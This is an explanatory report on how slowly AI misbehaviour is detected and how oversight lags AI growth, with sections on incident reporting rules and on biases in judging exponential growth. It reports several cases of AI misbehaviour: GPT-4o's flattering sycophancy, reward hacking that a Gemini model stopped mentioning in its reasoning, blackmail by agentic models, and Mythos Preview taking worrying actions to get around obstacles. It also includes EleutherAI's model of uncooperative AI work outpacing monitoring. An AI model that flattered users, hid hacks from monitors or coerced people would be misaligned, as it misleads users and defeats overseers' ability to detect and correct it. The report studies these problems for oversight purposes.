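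The model optimistically assumes that every case is eventually found. If overseers can find only a share f of the cases, the number of discoveries is f times what the formula gives. The remaining cases accumulate indefinitely, and no correction for delay can recover them.

### Five days in April

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually exact timeline of one failure. On Thursday, April 24, 2025, the company began sending ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o, and by Friday everyone had it. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

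OpenAI therefore took about three days from the start of the rollout to discover the problem, and about two more to repair it fully. Part of the delay came from giving too little weight to a warning it already had. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so it decided to go ahead. It later called this the wrong decision.

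The delay was only three days, probably because ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users could see the problem. With so many users, that was also enough time for a large stock of bad advice to build up. Restoring the old model stopped the flow of sycophantic answers but couldn't undo what people had already done because of them.

### Google's misplaced penalty

Users can't see a company train a model, so mistakes made during training may take longer to find. AI developers often read a model's written reasoning to check for reward hacking, in which the model takes a shortcut that earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning.

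Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of hacking, the figures imply the following for every 100 hacks at the start:

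| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Someone who searched the reasoning for telltale words would have seen a 61% drop, although the model mentioned only about 10% fewer hacks and used about a quarter more. The words probably fell more than the mentions because the model also wrote less about the hacks it did mention. In the backlog model's terms, the penalty slowed detection without reducing misbehaviour.

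In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. But this was a small run that Google did not use for any released model. The figures also compare the start of training with the end, so they can't show how long the mistake went unnoticed.

### An error that affected three models

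Anthropic made a similar mistake in training models that it did release. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 7, 2026) describes a technical error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected customers. In about 8% of training episodes, the error let the code that scores the model see its written reasoning. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

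Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, concluded that the error had gone unnoticed for a long time. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also describes two earlier incidents. In one, a different technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples. In the other, training exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

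Redwood Research argues that someone who looked at 100 random samples of what the scoring code received would probably have caught the 8% error. The arithmetic supports this, since an error that affects 8% of episodes has a 0.92^100 chance, or about 1 in 4,000, of appearing in none of the 100 samples. An error that affects 0.01% of episodes would have a 1% chance of appearing in 100 samples, and it would take about 30,000 samples to raise that chance to 95%.

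Both calculations assume that the checker knows what to look for. Redwood Research is also guessing about what happened inside Anthropic, and it notes that the company didn't rely much on written reasoning for its safety claims. Anthropic might have checked a more central part of its safety process more carefully.

Random checks also remove the need to correct for delay, because a random sample of this week's episodes gives an estimate of this week's rate. Overseers who wait for problems to come to light learn about the past, and mostly about problems that are easy to find.

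The error also shows a weakness in the backlog model, which treats cases as separate. When Anthropic found the error, it could trace every affected episode to one cause. This was one discovery if one counts causes, or a very large number if one counts episodes. The model's smooth curves suit a company with many small, unrelated failures better than one with a few large ones.

Mythos Preview's behaviour also surprised Anthropic. In early internal use, the model sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles to its tasks. Anthropic had seen loosely similar behaviour in training but couldn't tell how it would carry over to real work. It admits that it didn't know how much risk the model posed when staff first began using it. Staff saw the most worrying behaviour during this internal use, not in tests. Anthropic then added training exercises that penalised such behaviour.

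Fixing misbehaviour can also be slow. After Anthropic found that its models sometimes resorted to blackmail when working as agents, it needed several months to develop a remedy. New cases may keep occurring long after the first is discovered, so a count of discoveries can't show whether the misbehaviour has stopped.

### How epidemiologists correct for delay

Public health agencies have a similar problem. People who fall ill this week may not appear in official figures for several weeks, so a chart of cases by date of illness nearly always dips at the end, even when an epidemic is growing. Epidemiologists correct for this with nowcasting, which estimates the current number of cases from incomplete reports.

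They first record when each person fell ill and when the report arrived. For weeks old enough that all the reports are in, they calculate what share arrived within one week, within two weeks and so on. They then divide each recent week's count by the matching share. In the invented example below, 20% of reports arrive within one week, 50% within two, 80% within three and all of them within four.

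| Week of illness | Cases reported so far | Share that has usually arrived by now | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks ago | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Two weeks ago | 96 | 80% | 120 |
| Last week | 75 | 50% | 150 |
| This week | 36 | 20% | 180 |

Reported cases fall by almost two thirds while estimated cases rise by 80%. The estimate for the latest week is the least certain, because dividing by a small share magnifies chance variation. A count of 36 could easily have been 30 or 42, which would make the estimate 150 or 210. Epidemiologists therefore usually publish a nowcast as a range.

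The shares have to come from old cases, because recent data are still missing the cases with long delays, a problem statisticians call right truncation. In the backlog model, the average delay among the cases overseers find this month is T/(1 + gT), where T is the true mean delay and g is the growth rate of misbehaviour. If misbehaviour doubles every six months and T is 12 months, the cases found this month happened only five months ago on average. However long T is, that average can't exceed 1/g, about 8.7 months at this growth rate.

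Averaging the delays in known cases would therefore be a poor way to estimate the typical detection delay for AI. OpenAI's three-day delay is on record partly because it was so short. A problem that began in 2024 and takes five years to find won't be on record until 2029.

No one appears to have published a nowcast of AI incidents, and it would be difficult to do. Nowcasting needs many cases with known dates for both the incident and the report, and it works only if the delay between them stays about the same over time. AI companies keep changing how they monitor their models. If better monitoring meant that 40% of reports arrived in the first week instead of 20%, a nowcast based on the old share would estimate twice as many cases as there were.

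Nowcasting also cannot account for cases that nobody ever reports. Testing the monitoring on known examples is one way to estimate how many of these there are. When Anthropic tested part of its training monitor on a set of realistic reward hacks, the monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe issue. That figure covers only kinds of misbehaviour that Anthropic already knew about, and the monitor might do worse on others.

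AI companies are probably best placed to try nowcasting. A company that keeps logs can work out exactly when a misbehaviour happened after finding it, and minor misbehaviour is common enough to provide sufficient data. Outsiders mostly learn of incidents from the press or the companies themselves, often without being told when the problem began.

### How soon companies must report

Laws and codes now set deadlines for reporting the most serious incidents.

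| Rules | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice | Signatories that develop general-purpose AI | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or widespread infringements, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious incidents |

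California's deadlines took effect in January 2026. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories to the EU code must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The incident-reporting deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or the courts, were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for these systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new dates are December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The law firm Pinsent Masons had listed incident reporting among the rules that lawmakers planned to delay, so the deadlines probably don't bind anyone yet. The Act also required the European Commission to issue guidance on incident reports by August 2025, but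 Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the postponement.

The deadlines limit how long a company can take to report an incident, but not how long it can take to find one, so a company that rarely checks its systems can meet every deadline. In the California law, as published on the legal website CounselStack, the 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, they run from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of it. If discovery takes a year on average, waiting until the last day to report adds only 4% to the delay.

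The EU code does more to speed up detection itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the code's requirements, which include watching for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and giving users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. These steps help most with problems that outsiders can see, so they would have done little to reveal Anthropic's training error.

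Most of the misbehaviour described above would probably not be reportable anyway. California's law covers, among other incidents, a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. An error in training code doesn't qualify unless it leads to something much worse, so even if every developer complied fully, regulators would learn about only a small part of the misbehaviour.

Incident reports should at least show when incidents happened. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes that a California report must give the date of the incident, and the EU code calls for a timeline. Regulators could combine these with the date of discovery to calculate detection delays. In Europe, the Commission's AI Office will receive serious-incident reports directly from some providers, including those that build systems on their own general-purpose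 models, which should make the data easier to combine. The Commission also wants its approach to align with the OECD's common reporting framework.

California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly anonymised summaries by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. If a summary counts incidents only by the year in which companies reported them, readers won't be able to tell a rise in misbehaviour from faster detection or the discovery of old cases. A small table of incidents by year of occurrence and year of discovery would help them tell these apart. It still couldn't support a nowcast unless there were many serious incidents. If a state has received five reports of incidents from a given year, and half the reports usually arrive late, the true number might be ten, but it could easily be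 six or 15.

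## How does oversight capacity fall behind, and what do models of the gap show?

Oversight capacity can grow every year and still cover a shrinking share of what needs checking. In this invented example, the number of evaluations that AI systems require doubles each year, while the number overseers can do grows by 50%.

| Year | Evaluations required | Evaluations carried out | Gap | Share covered | Total missed so far |
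|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20 |
| 2 | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 100 |
| 3 | 400 | 180 | 220 | 45% | 320 |

Capacity more than doubles in two years, but the gap grows elevenfold. A minister who heard only that capacity had risen by 50% might conclude that overseers were catching up. A minister who saw the gap for the first two years and extended it in a straight line would expect a gap of 140 in the third year instead of 220. No experiment has tested whether officials make these mistakes about oversight.

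The same figures give the oversight lag, which is how many months oversight trails the capability and use of AI. In year 1, overseers could handle the workload of about four months earlier, but by year 3 they could handle only that of 14 months earlier. The lag grows by about five months a year even though overseers keep adding capacity.

Nobody counts how many evaluations the world's AI systems need, so the real gap may grow faster or slower than this, or not at all. One thorough evaluation can cover a model that millions of people use. But several of the delays that make up the oversight lag can be dated.

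### How long rules take

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which are now due to start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal.

The postponement added 16 months for stand-alone systems. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 16-fold in that time. With a doubling time of seven months, it will grow about fivefold. Legislators chose this delay, though, so it isn't evidence that they misjudged the growth.

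Some rules take effect much sooner. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and its deadlines for reporting incidents applied from January 2026. Governments can also revoke rules. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) lists an American executive order on AI from October 2023 that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A count of new rules is therefore a poor measure of how many are in force.

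Kolt and colleagues want governments to be able to act early. They argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken as the evidence improves, because a measure that would have worked at the start may no longer work. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which helps most before the disease has spread. Because a government acting on little information may write the wrong rule, they also want rules that are easy to revise. They expect the AI Act to be hard to amend, though officials can update some provisions without a new law. They add that it is unclear what information would lead the EU to change its list of high-risk systems.

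### How long outside reviews take

Independent evaluators work much faster than legislators, but their published findings still describe models that are weeks or months old. METR (2026) took about a month to publish its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. Three other METR assessments from 2026 took longer: its review of a February report on the risk that Anthropic's models could automate AI research; its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI; and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

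| What METR assessed | Date of the evidence | METR published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on sabotage risks | February 11 | March 12 | 29 days |
| Internal models at four companies | February 16 to March 16 | May 19 | 64 days from the end of the period |
| Anthropic's February report on automated research | February | May 8 | 69 to 96 days |
| Anthropic's August report on automated research | Models as of July 15 | November 5 | 113 days |

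These delays don't show a trend, because they are measured from different starting points. The last delay includes the time Anthropic took to write its own report. Measured from that report, the delay is between 66 and 96 days, about the same as for the February report.

New models arrive at a similar pace. Anthropic published reports on Opus 4.6 on February 11 and Mythos Preview on April 7, and METR published a test of Mythos 5 on June 9, so the models came roughly two months apart. Selected customers had already had Mythos Preview for a month when METR published its review of the February report, which covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

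In the August case, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned this almost four months later. Anthropic may have heard it sooner, since METR's staff were working inside the company by then. The delay before the public finds out is therefore an upper limit on how long the company must wait before it can act.

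Evaluators can also save time by testing less. For Mythos 5, METR ran a minimal set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It didn't find one, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to find one from testing alone. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but a more confident judgment would have taken more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

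This suggests that the gap in the first table may never appear as a queue. If developers don't wait for evaluators, evaluators can keep up with releases by testing each model less thoroughly, and a count of evaluations would then show no shortfall. The Mythos 5 test also shows that oversight capacity depends on tests as well as people. Once models can reliably do a task, it is no longer useful for finding their limits, so evaluators have to keep writing harder tasks to maintain the same capacity.

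Overseers' skills may also decline. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that overseers need to practice the work they hand over to AI. For example, a lawyer who only reviews AI-drafted contracts slowly gets worse at noticing what a contract has left out. If so, oversight capacity has an outflow that doesn't show up in headcounts. The evidence for this is thin. The article cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots missed about 55% of the errors they had the information to catch, but those studies show people trusting a machine too much, which can happen before they lose any skill. Nobody seems to have measured how fast AI evaluators lose their skills.

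### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic in August 2026, and in November OpenAI agreed to let some into its offices. This could shorten the lag because evaluators no longer have to wait for a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late for some of the worst risks, which may arise while a company is using a model internally. The behaviour that worried Anthropic in Mythos Preview first came to light during internal use.

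Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The stated aim was to bring evaluators' understanding of the company's systems closer to the company's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six people equipment and workspace but can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

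Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews. A week later, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though its staff would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. If the number of evaluations needed in the first table doubled every six months instead of every year, overseers would need 1,600 in year 3 and could still do only 180.

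Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. Regulators and other evaluators may therefore not learn for a long time what METR learned quickly.

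OpenAI's programme gives assessors less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining models during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's staff will see at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but they can't publish results about such models. OpenAI also approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

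Transluce itself says these terms are not comparable to the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's commitment.

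The dates give a rough idea of how long it takes to set up such a team. Altman made the promise on September 12, and OpenAI announced the agreements on November 16. Transluce's six weeks of access were due to start in early December, about 12 weeks after the promise, and end in mid-January. That is very fast compared with passing a law, but the teams consist of people who already worked as evaluators. Training new ones would presumably take much longer, and an evaluator who spends four months at OpenAI can't work at Google during that time.

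So embedding mainly gives existing evaluators better and earlier information, and adds little to the number of evaluations they can do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

### A limit that chases growth

In the first table, oversight has no effect on how fast the workload grows. Real oversight might slow AI development, for instance through rules that follow an incident. A team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, included this feedback in a system dynamics model in 2026. In the model, growing AI capability causes harm, harm causes public anger, anger leads to regulation, and regulation limits capability. Industry lobbying weakens the link between anger and regulation, while activism strengthens it. Each step takes time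 and loses some influence, so the team concluded that removing or shortening any step is valuable. Its example was transparency laws, which may look weak but could help a government respond sooner to a later incident.

The team also built a much smaller model of a growing quantity and a limiter that chases it. The equations here are a reconstruction from the team's description in words. Let C be the growing quantity, such as AI capability, L the limiter, such as regulation, and G the gap between them:

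G = C − L

change in C per year = aG

change in L per year = kG

Here a is how strongly the gap drives growth, and k is how strongly it drives the limiter. Subtracting the third equation from the second gives the change in the gap:

change in G per year = (a − k)G

If k is larger than a, the gap shrinks towards zero and C levels off. If they are equal, the gap stays the same and C grows linearly. If k is smaller, the gap and C both grow exponentially. The table starts with C at 100, no limiter and a = 0.5.

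| Strength of the limiter (k) | C after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,218 | 14,841 | 2.2 million | No limit |
| 0.4 | 424 | 959 | 3,295 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 350 | 600 | 1,100 | No limit |
| 0.6 | 297 | 416 | 532 | 600 |
| 1 | 192 | 199 | 200 | 200 |

A limiter that is too weak to stop the growth can still slow it greatly. With k at 0.4, C reaches 959 after ten years instead of 14,841. It is also hard to tell early on whether a limiter is strong enough to stop the growth, since k values of 0.4 and 0.6 give fairly similar results after five years but very different ones in the long run.

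This small model leaves out delay, a serious omission for a model of regulation. Suppose the limiter responds to the gap as it was some time ago. A k of 1 then closes the gap only if the delay is shorter than about 1.2 years. If the delay is longer than 1/a, which is two years here, no value of k closes the gap, so regulators in this extended model can't make up for the delay by reacting more forcefully. A weak response lets the gap keep growing, and a strong one overshoots, then overcorrects by more each time, much as many players did in the ordering games.

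None of these numbers describes the real world. Nobody knows how to measure capability and regulation in the same units, or what values a and k would have. In the model, regulation also slows capability growth, while many actual rules aim to make AI safer without slowing it down.

### Can AI help to oversee AI?

Kolt and colleagues argue that manual oversight may not work at the scale AI requires, so automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks. If AI systems do much of the monitoring, oversight capacity could grow as fast as AI use, but it would then depend on systems that may themselves misbehave.

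EleutherAI, an AI research group, modelled this problem in 2026. Its model divides the AI work that goes into building future AI into two stocks. Cooperative work helps humans oversee and correct the next generation of systems, and uncooperative work makes this harder. Each tends to produce more of its own kind, but cooperative work also produces some uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Other stocks represent known problems that monitoring covers and developers have fixed, known problems that monitoring covers but developers haven't fixed, and problems that monitoring doesn't cover.

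The model measures time in doublings of AI work instead of years. Developers catch and fix some of the uncooperative work, but each doubling brings new kinds of systems that are harder to monitor. If monitoring and repair keep up, the uncooperative share of the work stays small.

Under EleutherAI's central estimates, oversight doesn't keep up. The uncooperative share rises from 5% to settle at about 25%, well above the 10% threshold that EleutherAI treats as high risk but calls somewhat arbitrary. The share crosses that threshold when AI contributes about ten times as much as human developers do, which EleutherAI estimates happens roughly 1.4 years after the two contribute equally.

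Fairly small changes to the estimates give a very different outcome.

| Change to the central estimates | Uncooperative share in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Half as much leakage | Just under 10% |
| Uncooperative work reproduces about 30% less effectively | Just under 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Just under 10% |
| Developers fix known problems six times as fast | Just under 10% |
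| Only a tenth of misbehaviour passes itself on | About 1.5% |

The last row matters most. The central estimate treats all AI misbehaviour as if it tended to pass itself on to later systems. EleutherAI says this isn't true today but expects it to become truer, so the 25% figure depends on an unconfirmed prediction.

In the model, monitoring matters more than faster repair because developers can fix only the problems they have found. Even extremely fast repair leaves the uncooperative share at about 8%.

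EleutherAI also ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain estimates. In 35% of the runs, the share stayed below 10%. In some runs, observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI and human contributions became equal. Of these, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of the others, so a count of known misbehaviour gives some warning. But each run that ended well could be matched with one that ended badly and had almost the same observed misbehaviour, so a good record could not show that AI was under control.

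### Old models and new audits

The model predicts that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same older AI models, because monitoring tools improve while the tested models don't change. EleutherAI checked this against results Anthropic had already published. Anthropic's reports on new models also give misbehaviour scores for older ones, using the latest version of an automated audit called Petri. A given model's scores tended to rise from one report to the next.

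This fits the prediction but only weakly supports the model as a whole. EleutherAI looked at existing data rather than making a forecast and waiting. Anthropic also changed the AI that grades the answers in each report, so the scores could have risen because the grader became stricter. Almost anyone who expects auditing tools to improve would also predict this, whatever they think about uncooperative AI.

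If better detection explains the rise, overseers have been judging new models with tests that miss a good deal of misbehaviour. EleutherAI recommends keeping old models, audits and records of how developers used the models, so that researchers can later work out what share of the misbehaviour the original audits caught. That would help to measure the oversight lag even if the rest of the model of the gap is wrong.

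### False precision

Critics often object that such models turn vague ideas into exact numbers, which makes guesses look like knowledge. EleutherAI's 25% is open to this objection. EleutherAI based its estimate that monitoring catches half of today's misbehaviour on artificial tests, whose results ranged from about 30% to 90%, and on figures for how often organisations detect cyberattacks themselves. It also admits having no strong reason for the value it chose for another important input, the relative strength of monitoring. Quoting the 25% without these details would overstate how much EleutherAI knows.

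The AI Safety Camp team replies that precision had the opposite effect on its members, because having to write down a number for each link showed them how many of their assumptions they had never examined. That is believable for the people who built the model, but a minister who sees only the finished graph gets the number without learning about their doubts.

Another weakness of the method is that the team reconsidered the model's logic when a result seemed implausible. This can catch mistakes, but it also means the results aren't independent evidence for the team's expectations. The team had not yet systematically tested how much its results change when the inputs do. EleutherAI had tested this for its own model, which makes that model easier to criticise and more useful.

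EleutherAI's model also leaves out any policy response. Its equations imply that by the time the uncooperative share reached 25%, overseers would be seeing misbehaviour in about 8% or 9% of AI development work, more than three times today's estimated rate. Companies and governments would probably react to that, so the 25% figure is a projection of what would happen if everyone carried on as before. The AI Safety Camp model does include a political response, but nobody has measured the strength of the links it uses to represent that response.

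Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, suggests using simulations to look for a rule's side effects, such as companies moving a risky activity somewhere less visible, rather than to predict outcomes. Paz offers no data, but this is a sensible way to read both models, since a regulator could not use either one to predict how large the oversight gap will be in 2028.

Models of the gap are useful because they show which assumptions their conclusions depend on. Two people who disagree about whether oversight will keep up could use EleutherAI's model to find out why. One might expect most misbehaviour to spread to later systems, while the other expects a tenth of it to. That difference is enough to move the model's result from 25% to 1.5%. Researchers can then try to measure the share that spreads.

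## What helps people judge compounding growth?

The wording of a question about growth can greatly affect how well people answer it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) described the same epidemic to four groups of students, 459 in all, using different wording for each group. One group was the Swiss students described above, who forecast the epidemic from its daily growth rate.

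In every version, infections would rise from 974 to about 1 million in 30 days, or to only about 13,000 if hand-washing and social distancing slowed the growth. Half the students read that these measures would cut daily growth from 26% to 9%, and the other half read the equivalent statement that they would lengthen the doubling time from three days to eight. The students had to say either how many cases the measures would avoid in 30 days or how much time the country would gain before it reached 1 million cases.

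| Growth given as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rate | Cases avoided | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 94% |
| Doubling time | Cases avoided | about 985,000 | 82,000 | 87% |
| Daily rate | Time gained | 50 days | 60 days | 44% |
| Doubling time | Time gained | 50 days | 50 days | 36% |

The first two rows show how strong the mitigation bias mentioned earlier can be. Using doubling times alone raised the median answer almost tenfold, but it was still far too low. Asking about time removed the bias for the typical student.

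Time is easier to work out because it needs only multiplication. Going from 974 cases to 1 million takes ten doublings. That is 30 days at three days each and 80 days at eight days each, so the country gains 50 days:

time gained = number of doublings × increase in doubling time

Some of the good answers about time may have been lucky. Students who saw daily rates gave median answers of 30 days for the fast epidemic, 90 for the slow one and 60 for the time gained, which look like guesses of one, three and two months. Students who saw doubling times gave 30, 80 and 50, which look more like the results of a calculation. They also made fewer errors when forecasting each epidemic separately. For the fast one, 21% overestimated how long it would take to reach 1 million cases, compared with 42% of those who saw rates. The case for using doubling times and time gained together is therefore stronger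 than for using time gained alone.

Underestimating growth does not fully explain mitigation bias. Students who saw doubling times and were asked about cases gave median forecasts of 256,000 cases without the measures and 15,000 with them. The difference is about 240,000, but their median estimate of the number of cases the measures would avoid was only 82,000. When the question about the measures came first, three quarters of this group estimated fewer avoided cases than the difference between their own two forecasts.

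In a later analysis of the same data, Schonger and Sele found that answers were much more consistent when students had made both forecasts first. An adviser could therefore ask an official to estimate the number of cases with and without a measure before judging how many it would prevent. But consistent answers can still be wrong. An official who expects far too few cases without the measure will also expect it to prevent far too few.

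### Warnings and small steps

In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast tested two other kinds of help on Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small online tasks for pay (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020).

In one experiment, some participants read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine the virus spreading at a constant pace, when cases were doubling every three days. They then guessed the number of American cases on each of the past seven days. Their guesses curved upwards more than the guesses of people who had not read the warning, but still less than the actual case counts.

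The warning included the doubling time, so this experiment can't show that warning people about the bias helps on its own. The Swiss students mostly knew that others underestimate exponential growth but still underestimated it themselves, which suggests that the doubling time was the useful part. Evidence on teaching people about exponential growth is mixed. Schonger and Sele cite two studies in which teaching partly reduced the bias, including this experiment, and two in which it had almost no effect.

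In the other experiment mentioned earlier, all participants knew the doubling time, and some estimated a 15-day rise in three-day steps. Their final estimates were on average 173% higher than the others', or 2.7 times as high. Each step was exactly one doubling, so they only had to double a number five times.

*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) repeated this experiment with 128 German students in November 2020, after months of news about exponential growth. The students read that infections in the United States had risen from 25,000 to 50,000 in three days. Five more doublings would make 1.6 million. Students who got help gave estimates 142% higher than the others. The help included advice to double the number every three days, which the others had to work out for themselves, so part of the improvement may have come from this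 hint rather than the steps.

Jäckle and Ettensperger also reexamined the American data. They think 10% to 15% of the participants answered carelessly, because many gave absurdly high numbers at the first step. Such answers raise the average, so the 173% figure may be too high. The German result doesn't depend on those participants, and it is similar enough to the American one to make a real benefit likely.

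### Feedback and forecasts

Banerjee and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential Growth Bias in the Prediction of COVID-19 Spread and Economic Expectation*, compared four kinds of help in a randomised experiment with 700 Mechanical Turk workers in India. Participants learned that an unnamed country had 338 cases on day 0, 1,312 on day 5 and 4,661 on day 10. They then predicted the number on day 35 and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The country was the United States, which had 556,676 cases on day 35.

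| Help | Mean prediction | Share of the true number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33,325 | 6% |
| Predicting in five-day steps | 118,844 | 21% |
| Steps, with the true number given after each | 495,668 | 89% |
| Steps, with the true number shown on a graph after each | 500,233 | 90% |
| Steps, with a model's forecast range before each | 480,460 | 86% |

Banerjee and Majumdar overstate the effect of feedback when they conclude that feedback and forecast ranges eliminated the bias. People who received feedback knew the true number for day 30 before they predicted day 35, so they had to predict only five days ahead, while people without help had to predict 25 days ahead. When Banerjee and Majumdar averaged the errors over all the five-day steps, some bias remained in every group.

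Forecast ranges are more practical because a regulator can read them before knowing the outcome, but they help only if the forecast is accurate. In the first ten days, cases doubled about every 2.6 days. Growth then slowed, so extending that rate to day 35 would have given about 3.3 million cases, six times the real number. A model that missed the slowdown could have led people to estimate far too many cases.

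Another group predicted a series of numbers that grew 2.87-fold at each step, with no mention of a disease. Their predictions did not differ detectably from those of people who predicted disease cases in steps. This gives some reason to expect similar errors, and perhaps similar benefits from help, on other topics.

### Linear or logarithmic graphs?

Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear axis and equal multiples on a logarithmic one. On a logarithmic axis, the distance from 10 to 100 is therefore the same as from 100 to 1,000, and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Experiments seem to give conflicting results about which axis helps people judge growth better.

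Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of imaginary epidemics and asked them to forecast the number of cases on day 30. Forecasts from logarithmic graphs were close to correct when growth averaged 31% a day, while forecasts from linear graphs were too low. At the fastest growth rates, logarithmic graphs were clearly better than linear graphs only when the linear graph's axis extended far above the data. An axis can extend that far when a chart shows a new outbreak next to a much larger one.

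Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) found the opposite in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*. They showed a linear graph of COVID-19 deaths to half of about 2,000 Americans and a logarithmic one to the other half, then asked in which of two periods deaths had risen more. According to the researchers' summary, *People Do Not Understand Logarithmic Graphs Used to Visualize COVID-19*, 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. The logarithmic group also made worse forecasts. On average, they expected 71,250 deaths a week later, while the linear group expected 63,429. The actual number was 54,256.

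Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suspected that the best scale for a graph depends on the task. They showed 95 Lithuanian students one graph of an imaginary outbreak in three countries, with either a linear or a logarithmic axis.

| Task | Correct with linear graph | Correct with logarithmic graph |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number off the graph | 86% | 42% |
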